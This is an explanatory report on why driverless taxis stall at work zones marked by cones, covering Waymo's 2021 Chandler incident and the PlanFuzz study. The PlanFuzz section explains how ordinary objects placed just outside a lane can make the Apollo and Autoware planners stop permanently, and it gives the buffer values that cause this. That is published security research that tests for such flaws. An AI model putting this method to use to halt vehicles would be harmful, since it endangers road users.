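# Why traffic cones and construction zones stall robotaxis

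## How a robotaxi reads a road marked out with cones

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself with no human driver on board. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had 3,000 robotaxis in February 2026 and gave more than 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Cruise, a General Motors company, ran a rival service in San Francisco until October 2023. Cars from both fleets have repeatedly stopped at work zones, the stretches of road where cones, barricades, signs or workers mark a change for construction or repair. Some of these stops are ordinary waiting. Others are stalls, meaning stops in or beside traffic that the car does not end by itself within a normal waiting time. Waymos have also driven into work zones they should have stayed out of.

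Both mistakes arise somewhere in the steps of a driverless trip, which begin with a stored map and end, at worst, with a person coming out to drive the car away.

### One trip, step by step

The car starts with a detailed prebuilt map of lanes, signs and signals, which it compares with what it senses on the way. Waymo's map includes road profiles, traffic lights and other fixed features, according to a company help page, and the car uses it to plan its route before the trip begins. Cones are temporary, so an operator can add them to the map only if it learns of the road works early enough. Doing so helps a great deal. Kodiak, which makes self-driving trucks, says driving through a construction zone already on the map is much like regular driving, except that the truck must also track cones, dividers and workers. Waymo's list of changes for freeway work zones, filed with the US road-safety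 regulator NHTSA (2026), includes identifying planned zones better in advance. But cones set out for only two hours are unlikely to appear on any map, and *WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study of path planning in work zones, notes that onboard maps may not show even complete road closures.

On the road, the robotaxi's perception software turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and types. For a street with a repair crew, the list might include a van, a person and four separate cones, but no entry for the lane the cones close off.

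The planner is the software that decides whether to go, stop, turn or change lane, and along which path. It has to reconcile the map with the list of objects while obeying traffic rules, following the direction of each lane, and keeping a safety buffer, or minimum clearance, between the vehicle and any object (PlanFuzz, a 2022 security experiment, tested whether harmless objects could stop a planner). Some research systems reconcile the two explicitly. Sahu and colleagues describe one that switches between three modes: follow the map, follow the painted lanes, or follow the edge of the work zone. This works only if the system picks the right mode, and engineers write the switching rules by hand for layouts they have thought of. Waymo says publicly, in much less detail, that its sensors scan for blockages and that the car changes its route if it meets a situation that is difficult to navigate.

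When the planner can't find a good way to proceed, the car can request remote assistance from staff who answer its questions or suggest a path, normally without steering it. Waymo (2024) gives the example of a construction site where an unusual arrangement of cones marks a lane shift or closure. The agent sees live video from the car and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind both. The car initiates the request and can use or reject the advice. Waymo says its cars resolve most such situations without help.

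About 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for the 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. The median one-way delay on the connection is about 150 milliseconds to agents in the US and 250 milliseconds to agents abroad. Those figures don't include the time an agent takes to look at the scene, work out what the cones mean and reply.

Other operators describe a similar arrangement. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that human judgment helps in cases such as an unusual road closure, and that the truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. May Mobility, a shuttle and robotaxi company, wrote to the same senator that its agents can approve a vehicle's proposal to go outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. This matters at cones because the way round them often breaks a rule that normally applies, such as staying out of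 the opposing lane.

The companies insist that remote assistance is advice, not driving. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports one small exception: some US staff at Waymo can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane, though the company says this has happened only in training. The safety researcher Phil Koopman rejects the distinction. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argues that every robotaxi has remote drivers and that the car and assistant should be judged on their combined safety. Whatever the job is called, his second point fits work zones well, because a person who tells the software which lane is open when it cannot tell for itself is making a good part of the driving decision.

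If no usable answer comes, the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state for a trip that it cannot or should not continue. Aurora says that its truck may, for example, pull safely off the freeway when nobody responds. On a city street lined with parked cars, a vehicle may have nowhere to pull off, in which case it stops in the lane. Waymo tells passengers on its help page for interrupted rides that a car sometimes needs only a moment to work out how to proceed and then moves on by itself. The driver behind a stopped car cannot tell whether it will leave in ten seconds or twenty minutes.

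As a last resort, roadside assistance staff travel to a stalled vehicle and drive it away or clear the obstruction. Waymo promises riders that a team member will arrive within a few minutes, unlock the doors, take the driver's seat and complete the trip. If the area needs to be secured, the team may first work with police to put traffic cones around the car.

### Why cones are easy to detect and hard to read

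Crews use cones because people notice them. *Temporary Traffic Control* (2023), the work-zone part of the Federal Highway Administration's national manual on signs and markings, requires cones to be mostly orange, with reflective material or lights after dark. They must be at least 18 inches tall by day on slow roads and 28 inches at night or on fast roads. These features also make cones among the easiest street objects for a camera to detect.

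Cones are also officially traffic control devices. FHWA (2023) defines these as signs, signals, markings, channelizing devices and other devices that use colours, shapes, symbols, words, sounds or tactile information mainly to communicate a regulatory, warning or guidance message. Cones are channelizing devices, like drums and barricades, used to warn road users about the work and guide them past it. The manual includes driving automation systems among the intended readers. A cone therefore conveys an instruction, as a painted line does, and a planner that treats it purely as an obstacle will avoid hitting it but may miss that instruction.

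A cone's meaning depends on how it is arranged with others. Under FHWA rules, crews may use cones to channel traffic, divide opposing streams, divide lanes that run the same way, or mark out a short job, and a single cone looks the same in all four uses. The spacing makes cones even harder for software to interpret. The gap between cones in feet should not exceed the speed limit in miles per hour where the row slants across a lane, or twice the speed limit where it runs along the road. On a 25 mph street, that allows gaps of 25 and 50 feet, both wide enough for a car to drive through easily. People see the row as a line, but software that lists each object separately represents it as a few small items with a lot of free space between them.

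Software therefore has to work out which cones to connect, and it can connect the wrong ones. Sahu and colleagues give an example from earlier research, which grouped cones by drawing a convex hull around them, the shape a rubber band takes when stretched around a set of pegs. If the group includes cones from both sides of the road, the hull covers the open corridor between them, and the software registers a blocked road even though it has detected every cone correctly.

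*WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in vision-language models, AI models that take in images and text and, in this case, output a driving path. The models detect cones and barriers but then reason from things common in ordinary traffic, such as traffic lights and pedestrians. They overlook the cones that define the way through, so the predicted path departs from the one the human driver took. This is decent evidence that detecting cones and working out the path they mark are separate skills, though these were research models working from recorded video in a public work-zone dataset, and Waymo's software may do much better.

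Cones can also close lanes that are still painted on the road and mark out new lanes where there is no paint. FHWA wants crews to remove or cover markings that contradict the intended path, but for jobs of up to three days it accepts devices that emphasize the right path instead. Most maintenance and utility work takes less than a day, so at a typical job the old lines stay and the cones contradict them. For longer jobs, California's transport department, Caltrans, warns in *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026) that automated systems can misinterpret half-removed markings and scars in the pavement and put the vehicle in the wrong position.

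All of this assumes that the cones stand in a tidy row. FHWA tells crews to remove devices as soon as practical once the work no longer needs them, and to guard against wind and passing traffic knocking cones over or shifting them, but crews do not always manage it. On the shortest jobs, setting up and clearing the zone often takes longer than the repair, and the manual then allows a simplified layout with fewer devices. A single cone lying near a kerb might be left over from finished work, knocked out of a row, or the only warning of a hole.

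Even a layout that follows the manual can be misleading. When a road is legally closed but residents still need access, crews usually do not extend the barricades across the full width, so a gap wide enough to drive through does not mean that the road is open. FHWA acknowledges that no set of drawings covers every situation and concludes that the key factor in zone safety is "proper judgment". Its guidance is for the people who lay out the zone, but whoever drives through it also needs judgment.

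### Four points at which a vehicle can fail

A vehicle can go wrong at a work zone in four separate places:

1. It does not detect the object. A truck hides the cone, or the cone lies flat, and perception produces no entry for it.
2. It detects the object but misreads what the arrangement means. The rubber-band error is one example; treating a lane closure as a scatter of unrelated obstacles is another.
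3. It understands the arrangement but finds no path that its rules permit. The open lane may lie across a solid line, or the gap may be narrower than the car plus its safety buffer.
4. It gets wrong advice from a person. After a Waymo stalled at a coned-off lane in Chandler, Arizona, in 2021, the company said that its remote team had "provided incorrect guidance", as Autoblog (2021) reported.

The later cases, from Chandler to the 2026 recall, can be grouped by these four points, though not always clearly. A bystander sees a stopped car whether it misread a row of cones or was forbidden to take a path, and would usually need the operator's logs to tell which.

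Misreading deserves particular suspicion because the human backup can miss it. Waymo's remote agents do not watch cars continuously; they respond when a car requests help. (The help page for interrupted rides tells passengers that Waymo monitors all its active cars. Both can be true if Waymo monitors the state of the fleet and not each driving decision.) A car requests help when its planner is uncertain about a row of cones, so if the planner has settled on a wrong reading, the car drives on without requesting help.

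Waymo's 2026 changes for freeways seem to address this. They improve recognition of work zones, give those zones more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it detects that it may be in one. Slowing down despite the uncertainty is sensible when the software cannot fully interpret a scene, though on a city street the same caution could make the car stop more often.

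### A worked example: turning right into a coned-off lane

Suppose a robotaxi is about to turn right from a side street onto a road with two lanes in its direction and a 25 mph limit. A crew has closed the nearer lane with cones placed 50 feet apart along the dashed line between the lanes, and the workers are at lunch.

The prebuilt map shows both lanes open, and its stored path for the right turn ends in the nearer one, as right turns normally do. The sensors detect six cones that are not on the map, but everything else they detect agrees with it, including the position of the dashed line and the steady traffic in the farther lane.

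A human driver would wait for a gap and turn wide, into the farther lane. To do the same, the planner must treat six separate cones as the new edge of the road, use a path that differs from the stored one, and find a gap in traffic while keeping its safety buffer from the cones. The second point of failure is not recognizing the row as an edge, and the third is recognizing it but not being permitted to turn wide.

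A robotaxi that groups cones incorrectly can either drive into a closed lane or stall. If its planner treats the six cones as separate obstacles, it can follow the stored path into the closed lane without touching any of them, because the path itself is still clear. If the planner groups the cones with a sign or barrier on the near kerb, it may treat the whole road as blocked and stop.

Waiting works less well behind cones than behind a delivery van, because the van will leave but the cones stay until somebody picks them up. The car could instead skip the turn and take another route, unless it is in a right-turn-only lane. It could also ask remote assistance whether the nearer lane is closed. A correct answer may get the car moving in seconds, but a wrong one sends it into the work zone or leaves it where it is.

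The later the robotaxi detects the row of cones, the fewer of these choices it has. If it detects the row thirty metres before the corner, it still has all of them. If it detects the row only halfway round, it can no longer drive straight on, and reversing would take it back towards the cars behind. It can then push into the farther lane, enter the closed one, or stop across the mouth of the side street and wait for a person.

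## Chandler, 2021: a Waymo stalls at a coned-off lane

In May 2021 a driverless Waymo in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, stopped before a right turn because cones closed the lane it was due to enter. Over the next twenty minutes or so it blocked a road, drove away from the crew sent to help it and got stuck among more cones a few blocks away. The passenger, Joel Johnson, filmed all of it as ride number 54 in the robotaxi series he posts on YouTube under the name JJRicks.

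Oitzman dates the ride to 3 May in *Passenger of confused Waymo robotaxi discusses what went wrong*, the page for a podcast interview with Johnson, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 347* gives 6 May. Waymo then had about 600 vehicles, half of them in Chandler and three neighbouring cities, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless Waymo taxi gets stuck in Chandler traffic, runs from support crew*. By February 2026 the fleet was five times that size. Waymo has changed its software and procedures since 2021, so the ride is evidence about the system it used then.

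### The ride, minute by minute

The approximate timeline below counts from the first stop, about twelve and a half minutes into the video. Most of the timings come from Vice's *Waymo Self-Driving Car Gets Stuck by Cones, Drives Away From Assistance*.

- Minute 0: The car waits at a stop sign on a side street instead of turning right onto a four-lane road. Johnson notices that the screen inside shows its planned path running into the closed lane, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Goes Rogue, Blocking Traffic & Evading Capture*. A pickup truck comes up behind, and he gestures at it to go round.
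- Minute 1: A Waymo employee, speaking through the car's audio system, sends roadside assistance. She asks Johnson to keep his seat belt on in case the car starts moving again.
- About minute 4: The car makes the turn by itself. It enters the open left lane, moves partly over towards the closed one and stops across the line between them. Other cars can still pass on the left.
- About minute 8: The car reverses a few feet and now blocks the whole open lane. Drivers honk and cross a double yellow line to get round it, according to ABC 17 News' *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse*, which carries a CNN report.
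- About minute 9: A construction worker in a flatbed truck collects the cones, as Engadget's *Waymo had to rescue an autonomous van that was confused* describes. One of them stood directly in front of the car. The car stays where it is.
- A few minutes later: The car pulls away while the employee is still telling Johnson that help is coming. "Are we moving?" she asks. It drives for about a minute and stops among more cones.
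- At the second set of cones: Roadside assistance catches up. Johnson warns the employee that the car is going to escape, and as the rescue driver approaches, it does drive off, but only a short way.
- The handover: The car stops for good and its doors unlock. The rescue driver gets in and drives Johnson to his destination, about 20 minutes late. Waymo waives the fare.

The accounts disagree about how close the rescuers were when the car first drove off. BBC's *Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help* reports that it left as they arrived, whereas CNN reports that they arrived only at the second set of cones. In reply to a reader's question, Brad Templeton, who had written about the ride for Forbes, said that Johnson points out the rescue vehicle passing in the opposite lane and that the driver himself appears only at the end. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the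 software reacted to the rescue vehicle, although headlines used the timing to describe the car as fleeing its rescuers. The car seems to have set off whenever it had a path it could use, and twice it did so while someone was on the way to stop it.

### The wrong advice

In its statement to Johnson, Waymo blamed its own staff. It said the car detected an unusual situation and requested more information from a remote specialist, whose incorrect guidance made it hard for the car to resume its route. Waymo told CNN that the "improper" guidance was meant to revise the car's trajectory, but declined to elaborate.

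On this account, the car requested help before it received any bad advice, so the advice can explain why the car did not recover but not why a row of cones stopped it.

Waymo has never said publicly what the specialist told the car. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) lists three things that remote staff can do: mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path for it to consider. A mistake with any of these could have caused trouble at this corner. Marking the left lane as closed would have left only the lane behind the cones, while asking for the right lane or drawing a bad path would have sent the car towards them. The remark about trajectory fits a lane request or a drawn path better than a mislabelled closure, but the list was published three years after the ride. Seven months before the ride, in a description of its safety framework, Waymo (2020) said only that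 staff could confirm what the system was seeing and provide additional information.

In *Waymo Peforms Embarrassingly In Construction Cone Situation*, Templeton (2021) wonders whether staff told the car that the cones were not there, or that the road had only one lane. He also suspects that the bad advice came before the first stop, because the car took a strange detour on the way. The detour is thin evidence, because Johnson complains in the same video that Waymos often take odd shortcuts through neighbourhoods.

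In a comment under the article, Templeton also suggests that the car relies very heavily on what remote staff tell it and gets stuck when their instructions conflict with what it senses. Waymo says the car can reject advice. Both could be true if the software can reject a path that runs through a cone but still retain a false statement about which lane is open. One wrong answer could then keep causing trouble long after the exchange with remote staff ended. That would fit a car that kept stopping along the same work zone, but it is a guess about software that nobody outside Waymo has examined.

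### Whether the car was safe

Waymo also said in its statement that the car operated safely until roadside assistance arrived. That seems fair with regard to Johnson. Vice judged that he was never in particular danger and compared the blocked lane to a breakdown with the hazard lights on. It added that a more aggressive car might have done something dangerous at the cones and hurt someone. This is a reasonable defence of stopping. Waymos did later make the opposite mistake, driving past ramp closure signs into freeway work zones, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

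The claim is much weaker for everyone else on the road. Templeton objects that blocking a lane is not safe, because it forces other drivers into the construction zone or the oncoming lane. The rescue driver also had to walk into traffic to reach the car. Jalopnik's *Watch A Waymo AV Get Freaked Out By Traffic Cones, Block Traffic* found little that looked dangerous but noted one near miss, in which the Waymo braked suddenly to avoid a car passing on its left. The comparison with a breakdown is also incomplete, because someone walking up to this car could not count on it to stay still, as a broken-down car would.

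Part of the disagreement is about what a safe stop is. Waymo's safety report (2020), published the September before the ride, uses "safe stop" and "minimal risk condition" interchangeably. It says that a Level 4 system, the grade of automation Waymo claims for its cars, can reach that condition without expecting a human to take over. The report discusses this mainly as a response to system failures, such as a main computer breaking down. In Chandler, nothing had broken, but the car stopped in a traffic lane because it had run out of things it was prepared to do.

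Bryant Walker Smith, who studies automated vehicles at the University of South Carolina, has spent years trying to get a minimum standard written into the definition of a minimal risk condition. He returned to the subject in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, after Waymos stopped in intersections and travel lanes during a power outage in San Francisco. He writes that if a car waiting for remote help pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not, it arguably belongs in Level 3 rather than Level 4. By that test, most of the Chandler stops would count against Waymo. The wait at the stop sign is more forgivable, since it was on a side street and at least one car got past.

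### Car, remote staff and road crew

Experts who watched the video for CNN criticized the recovery more than the first stop. Noah Goodall, who researches vehicle automation at the University of Virginia, found the first mistake understandable, the second strange and the third "jaw-dropping". Smith was surprised that nobody ordered the car to stay put so that the road crew could take over. He saw poor coordination between the car, the remote staff and the people on the ground.

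Waymo evidently had a way to freeze the car. Templeton writes that at the end of the ride, a signal froze it and unlocked the door for the rescue driver. Until then, the car could still drive away. He thinks freezing it once the driver was within a minute of getting in would have avoided most of the trouble.

The dispatching made matters worse. When the car finally turned the corner, Waymo's system stopped classifying it as stranded and canceled the crew. CleanTechnica reports that the employee on the line discovered this only after the car had gotten stuck again, and had to request a crew again. Several cars shared the crews, which waited in a central area, usually two to five miles away. A car that kept getting partly free could therefore wait longer for help than one that stayed stuck.

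Templeton recommends sending a crew at the first sign of a stall and turning it back only once someone confirms that the problem is over. If the problem looks likely to recur, as it does in a long work zone, the crew should come anyway. Freezing the car early has a drawback, since the car then cannot clear the lane even if it finds a way out. In Chandler that drawback would have been small, because the first restart took the car from a quiet side street to the middle of a main road, and the next one lasted about a minute.

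The employee's surprise when the car moved doesn't necessarily mean that the remote specialist was surprised too. Waymo's *Application Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Tester Program* (2018), a filing for driverless tests in California, lists separate training for fleet response specialists and rider support agents. If Waymo divided the work the same way in Arizona, the person talking to Johnson was probably not the one advising the car. Templeton assumes that a member of the remote assistance staff was watching throughout and talking to the passenger, but there may have been two people with different screens, and the one reassuring the passenger may have had no warning of what the car was about to do.

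Johnson was a third source of information, and Waymo seems to have made little use of him. He had seen at once that the right lane was closed. Remote staff who joined later, when the car was already among the cones, would have had to look back through the recording to learn this. Templeton would have let Johnson explain the layout and, as a last resort, would let a licensed, vetted passenger drive. Asking Johnson would have been easy, but Templeton admits that letting passengers drive risks having them unbuckle or climb out in traffic, and he expects liability lawyers to hate the idea.

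How many crews a company should keep nearby depends on how often its cars get stranded, and the available figures differ widely. Templeton supposes that Waymo had driven about 8 million miles in its Chandler project. He says that even 16 strandings over that distance, or one per 500,000 miles, would be about as frequent as police-reported crashes among human drivers. Johnson, however, told the employee that he had been stranded about twice before, and he told FOX 10 that he had travelled over 1,000 miles in these cars. Three strandings in 1,000 miles would be about 1,500 times Templeton's rate.

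The two figures may measure different things. Templeton meant spectacular failures, and his 16 was an illustration, since he acknowledges that outsiders don't know how many go unreported. Johnson's earlier strandings may have been brief, and he firmly defended the technology, saying it had worked fine in his 53 other videos. Still, after 146 rides he was not astonished to be stuck, which suggests that milder stalls were fairly ordinary in 2021.

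### Did an out-of-date map cause it?

The usual explanation for the stall is that the car relied on a map that no longer matched the road. CNN put this mildly, reporting that cars that depend on detailed maps can struggle when cones or closures change the road. A commenter under Templeton's article went further, saying that the map was out of date and the result was "incredibly predictable".

Templeton disagreed. He argued that the map was correct and that the car saw the added cones and placed them correctly. By his account, the car registered that it could not interpret them, asked for advice and got the wrong instructions. The screen in the car supports him on the cones. Jalopnik found that it showed them before the turn, while they were still round the corner, and marked them clearly again where the car stopped afterwards, so an old map had not hidden them from the sensors.

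Templeton is right about the geometry, but a map with accurate lane lines can still be wrong about which lanes are open. Waymo's map presumably listed the right lane as open, though it was closed that day. Johnson saw the car's planned path running into the closed lane. This could have happened because the stored route still influenced the planner after perception had found the cones, or because a specialist had just told the car that the lane was open. The written accounts do not establish whether the advice came before or after Johnson noticed the path, so we cannot tell from the path whether the map or the specialist was responsible.

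The arrangement of the cones may matter more than either. Waymo's 2020 safety report says that perception can tell when a lane is blocked "because of the many cones in front of it". But Templeton points out that the cones on this road showed which lane was closed only at intersections. Between intersections, a driver saw an occasional cone on the line dividing the two lanes, rather than in front of either one, and could not tell from that view alone which lane was closed.

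A human driver handles this by remembering the last corner or following the other cars. Templeton presumes that the Waymo did neither, because many robotaxi teams concentrate on the present and the very recent past. If he is right, the car treated each new set of cones as a new problem, even though what it had seen a block or two earlier would have solved it. This explains the second stop better than an outdated map does, but it is still his inference from watching the car.

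It is also unclear whether a car without a map would have done better, since it would still have had to choose a side of the cones. A map that already showed the closure probably would have helped. Templeton guesses that in a well-run system a car would be the first to meet an unlogged work zone about one time in a million. In its statement, Waymo called this an "extended work zone" but did not say whether it had known about the zone beforehand.

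### What only Waymo's logs could settle

The video shows the order of events, roughly how long each stop lasted, where the car stood and that it had detected the cones. The passenger's screen shows objects and an intended path, but not which lanes the software counted as open, how it grouped the cones or what instructions remote staff had sent.

After the worker cleared the cones, the car stayed where it was for a few minutes, then left without any obvious prompt. Templeton suggests that the software may have been waiting for a human to confirm that the closure was over. It could just as well be that a specialist withdrew the bad advice just before the car left, or that the planner took that long to discard the old closure. A passenger couldn't tell these explanations apart, but Waymo should be able to see from its logs when each request and reply went out, whether the car accepted the advice,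 and what changed just before it moved. The company said only that it had assessed the event and "improved our operational process", which sounds more like a change to staff procedure than to the software.

The display shows that the car detected the cones, which rules out the first of the four points at which a vehicle can fail at a work zone. The evidence for the fourth, wrong advice from a person, is Waymo's own admission. A company selling driverless rides may well prefer to blame a person rather than its software, but Waymo identified a specific step and the admission embarrassed it, so its account deserves a good deal of weight. Wrong advice cannot be the whole cause, though, because the car had already asked for help.

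So the first failure probably happened at the second or third point. The car's path into the closed lane suggests that it misread the row of cones. At the later stop, though, Jalopnik thought the car was trying to plot a path between the cones. A planner might do that because it has misread the row or because its rules forbid every better route. The security researchers who developed PlanFuzz used this video in 2022, and they looked for the second kind of failure in driving software whose code they could read.

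## PlanFuzz, 2022: testing whether harmless objects can stop a planner

A planner can receive a correct picture of an open road and still stop because its rules reject every path. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) introduced PlanFuzz, a tool for finding such stops by testing the software directly. They ran it on the planners of Apollo and Autoware, two open-source systems that can drive a real car. Apollo comes from Baidu, a Chinese technology company that also operates robotaxis.

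The Chandler stall was part of the motivation for PlanFuzz. The researchers suspected that the planner had caused that stall too, but they could not be certain.

The PlanFuzz paper calls the problem semantic denial of service. An ordinary denial-of-service attack keeps a website from serving its users, often by flooding it with requests. A semantic attack makes a planner give up a safe manoeuvre by adding ordinary objects to the scene, without hacking anything. The program keeps running as written, but it wrongly decides to stop or to abandon a turn or lane change that the trip depends on.

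The same thing can happen without an attacker, for instance when somebody dumps boxes by the roadside. Wan and colleagues treat it as a security problem because an attacker could cause it repeatedly and choose where it does the most harm. Qi Alfred Chen, one of the researchers, pointed out in a UC Irvine press release (2022) that the car can't tell the two cases apart.

### A rule for when stopping is wrong

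Software testers can easily recognize a crash as a failure. A stop is harder to judge, since it may be exactly what the situation calls for. The rule that PlanFuzz tests is that if the lane is safe to drive, the planner must not stop. To make "safe to drive" something a program can check, the researchers drew on common driving norms, including California's driver handbook, and set a condition for each type of object:

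- A static object, such as a box or a parked bicycle, lies completely outside the lanes the car plans to use.
- A pedestrian is off the road and shows no sign of moving towards those lanes.
- Another vehicle either follows the car at a safe distance or keeps to a different lane.

If every object in the scene meets its condition, the planner should continue what it was doing. A box in the middle of the lane fails the condition, so stopping for it doesn't count as a flaw. The researchers applied the rule, with a few additions, to eight situations: following a lane on single-lane and multi-lane roads, changing lanes, borrowing the oncoming lane to pass an obstruction, crossing three kinds of intersection, and parking.

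### How an empty lane comes to count as blocked

The clearest example is a check in Apollo 5.0 that decides whether the current lane has enough room for the car. It works in three steps:

1. The planner takes the two lane lines as the left and right limits of the usable space.
2. For each static object, it adds a safety buffer of 0.4 m to the side facing the lane. If the buffer reaches past the current limit, the planner moves the limit inwards to match.
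3. It measures the width that remains. If this is less than the width of the car, set at 2.11 m, it marks the lane as blocked.

Take a lane 2.7 m wide, the minimum that Wan and colleagues cite for urban areas, with an object just outside each line. Neither object is in the lane, but both buffers are:

2.7 m − (2 × 0.4 m) = 1.9 m

That is 21 cm too narrow for the car, so the planner marks an empty lane as blocked. On a single-lane road, the car has no other lane to use, so it stops and stays stopped because the objects don't move.

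The 2.7 m lane would pass the check if it were at least 2.11 + 0.8 = 2.91 m wide, or if the buffer on each side were no more than (2.7 − 2.11) ÷ 2 = 0.295 m. A 3 m lane passes with 9 cm to spare, which may help explain why the flaw went unnoticed in ordinary testing.

That last figure is also the car's actual clearance. A car 2.11 m wide in the centre of a 2.7 m lane has 29.5 cm on either side, so Apollo correctly calculates that it can't keep 40 cm away from both objects. The design error is making 40 cm a condition for moving at all, when a human driver would slow down and pass with 30 cm.

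Reducing the buffer leaves less margin for sensors that misplace an edge by a few centimetres, a car that strays slightly from its path, or an object that tips over or shifts in the wind. Cutting it from 0.4 m to 0.295 m removes about a quarter of that margin wherever the planner uses the same constant, including on fast, wide roads where the original buffer caused no problem. At 0.295 m, the permitted corridor would be exactly as wide as the car, so a practical value would have to be lower still.

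Autoware has the same flaw in different code. Its planner generates several parallel paths and rejects any that would bring the side of the car within 1.2 m of an object. If it rejects them all, the car stops. Because this buffer is three times the size of Apollo's, the problem extends to single-lane roads up to 4.35 m wide. Even highway lanes are typically only 3.6 m wide.

A lane between two rows of cones has the same shape as a narrow lane with a box on each side. If a planner treated cones as ordinary static objects and used Apollo's check, it could stop at a layout that a road crew had set up to guide it through.

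### How PlanFuzz searches

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. PlanFuzz starts from uneventful drives recorded in a simulator. Each planning decision in a recording serves as a separate starting scene, and there are about 28,800 of them. (The introduction to the paper gives 11,912, but its itemized list of drives adds up to 28,880.)

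PlanFuzz adds objects at random positions, then corrects any placement that breaks the rule, for example by moving a box out of the lane. It runs the planner on the altered scene and measures how close the code came to deciding to stop.

PlanFuzz needs this measurement because the planner's output gives little guidance. A decision to keep going looks the same whether the car had half a metre or two centimetres to spare. PlanFuzz therefore reads the numbers that the code compares while making the decision, such as the remaining lane width and the width of the car. It also accounts for how many more branches in the code lie between the current result and a stop.

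Next, the tool evolves its test cases by keeping the scenes that came closest to making the planner stop, swapping objects between them and shifting the objects. It then runs the planner again. The search ends when the planner stops in a scene that satisfies the rule, or after 100 generations without improvement. Over the generations, the boxes move towards positions that make the planner stop, but they never enter the lane.

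PlanFuzz requires the planner's source code, and somebody has to mark where in the code a stop decision can occur. A researcher who knew the code did this in less than an hour. PlanFuzz is therefore practical for a company checking its own planner, but outsiders cannot run it on Waymo's.

### Nine flaws in three planners

Wan and colleagues tested Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and a planner from Autoware.AI 1.14.0, and all three broke the rule. PlanFuzz found nine flaws, seven in both Apollo versions and two in Autoware. Eight can prevent the car from reaching its destination, and seven of those can make it stop permanently. The ninth causes an emergency stop. The researchers confirmed that Apollo 6.0, the latest version at the time, still had all seven Apollo flaws.

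| Software | Situation | Harmless object | Result | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Following a lane | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop | Fixed safety buffer |
| Apollo | Changing lanes | A car following behind | No lane change | Planner counts the follower as being in the target lane |
| Apollo | Passing a stopped vehicle | Another object ahead of that vehicle | Permanent stop | Planner mistakes the two for a traffic queue |
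| Apollo | Passing a stopped vehicle | Objects off the road | Permanent stop | Coding error in a check for a blocked view |
| Apollo | Traffic lights | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop | Distance threshold too large |
| Apollo | Traffic lights | A pedestrian leaving the intersection | Emergency stop, possibly permanent | Planner mistakes leaving for approaching |
| Apollo | Stop sign | Parked bicycles off the road | Permanent stop | Planner counts them as waiting traffic |
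| Autoware | Following a lane | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop | Fixed safety buffer |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Vehicles in neighbouring lanes | Emergency stop | Fixed safety buffer |

Autoware's shorter list doesn't make it the better planner. Its recorded drives covered only lane following, while Apollo's covered all eight situations.

In the three buffer flaws, the planner interprets the scene correctly, but its rules permit no path. In five of the others, it misjudges what a person, vehicle or bicycle is about to do. One of these, the queue error, comes from a sensible precaution. Before Apollo borrows the oncoming lane to pass a stopped vehicle, it checks whether something is blocking that vehicle, because otherwise it might pull out to overtake a whole line of cars waiting in a jam. But the simplified code that Wan and colleagues print has no time limit, so it treats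 a parked van with a box in front of it as a queue indefinitely.

A similar error occurs at stop signs, where Apollo lists the vehicles and bicycles that reached the intersection first and waits for them to leave. The list can include a bicycle up to 5 m from a lane, even one with no rider. Apollo's programmers foresaw that this wait might never end and added a timeout, but it applies only when the list has one entry.

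Wan and colleagues checked every flaw by hand and report no false positives. That is true by their own rule, but the rule is debatable for the standing pedestrian. Many careful drivers would stop for a person standing beside a crosswalk in case that person stepped out, so the initial stop may not be wrong, though waiting there forever clearly is.

The researchers also compared PlanFuzz with Protobuf-mutator, a general fuzzing tool that alters a program's input data without accounting for lanes or traffic. They ran each tool ten times from each of seven starting scenes, for up to 24 hours per run. Protobuf-mutator found none of the nine flaws, while PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average. The researchers chose scenes from which PlanFuzz had already found the flaws, which favored it somewhat but hardly explains why Protobuf-mutator found none.

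In a second comparison, the researchers switched off the measurement that guides the search, so the tool placed rule-abiding objects at random. It still found all nine flaws, and even the hardest took only about 21 minutes on average. The harmless layouts that stop these planners therefore can't be extremely rare, at least in the scenes tested.

### From the simulator to a parking lot

In its main tests, PlanFuzz gave the planners the exact position, size and type of every object. On a real car, perception might misplace or miss an object, which could change how the planner behaves. To check this, Wan and colleagues tested three of the flaws more than ten times each in a simulator with the complete driving software, including perception.

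In one simulation, Autoware stopped about 10 m short of two cardboard boxes beside a clear lane. It had not moved after about 30 minutes, and the researchers confirmed from the code that it never would. In another, Apollo waited indefinitely at a stop sign because of parked bicycles, although the intersection was empty. In the third, Apollo needed to change lanes to turn left but stayed in its lane because of a car behind it, even though the target lane was empty.

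For the physical experiment, the researchers marked out a 3.5 m wide lane in a parking lot and set a cardboard box and a trash can beside it. A person drove a Lincoln MKZ with a lidar sensor along the lane because letting the software drive seemed too risky. They then fed the recorded sensor data to Autoware, which detected both objects correctly and output a stop decision in every frame.

This is good evidence that the flaw also occurs with real sensor data, but no car stopped itself. UC Irvine described the set-up more generously, as a course to test how driverless cars react to ordinary objects. Its press release also lists traffic cones among the objects that can halt a car, but the experiments described in the paper used boxes, bicycles, a trash can, pedestrians and other vehicles. Extending the result to cones is a reasonable inference for the lane-width check, because that check depends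 on where an object's edge is.

### Why most of the flaws are hard to fix

Only one of the nine, the error in the check for a blocked view, looks like an ordinary programming mistake. Apollo's code fails to reset some values between one object and the next, and a patch would probably fix it. The other eight come from thresholds and rules chosen for safety, so fixing them means deciding how much caution to give up.

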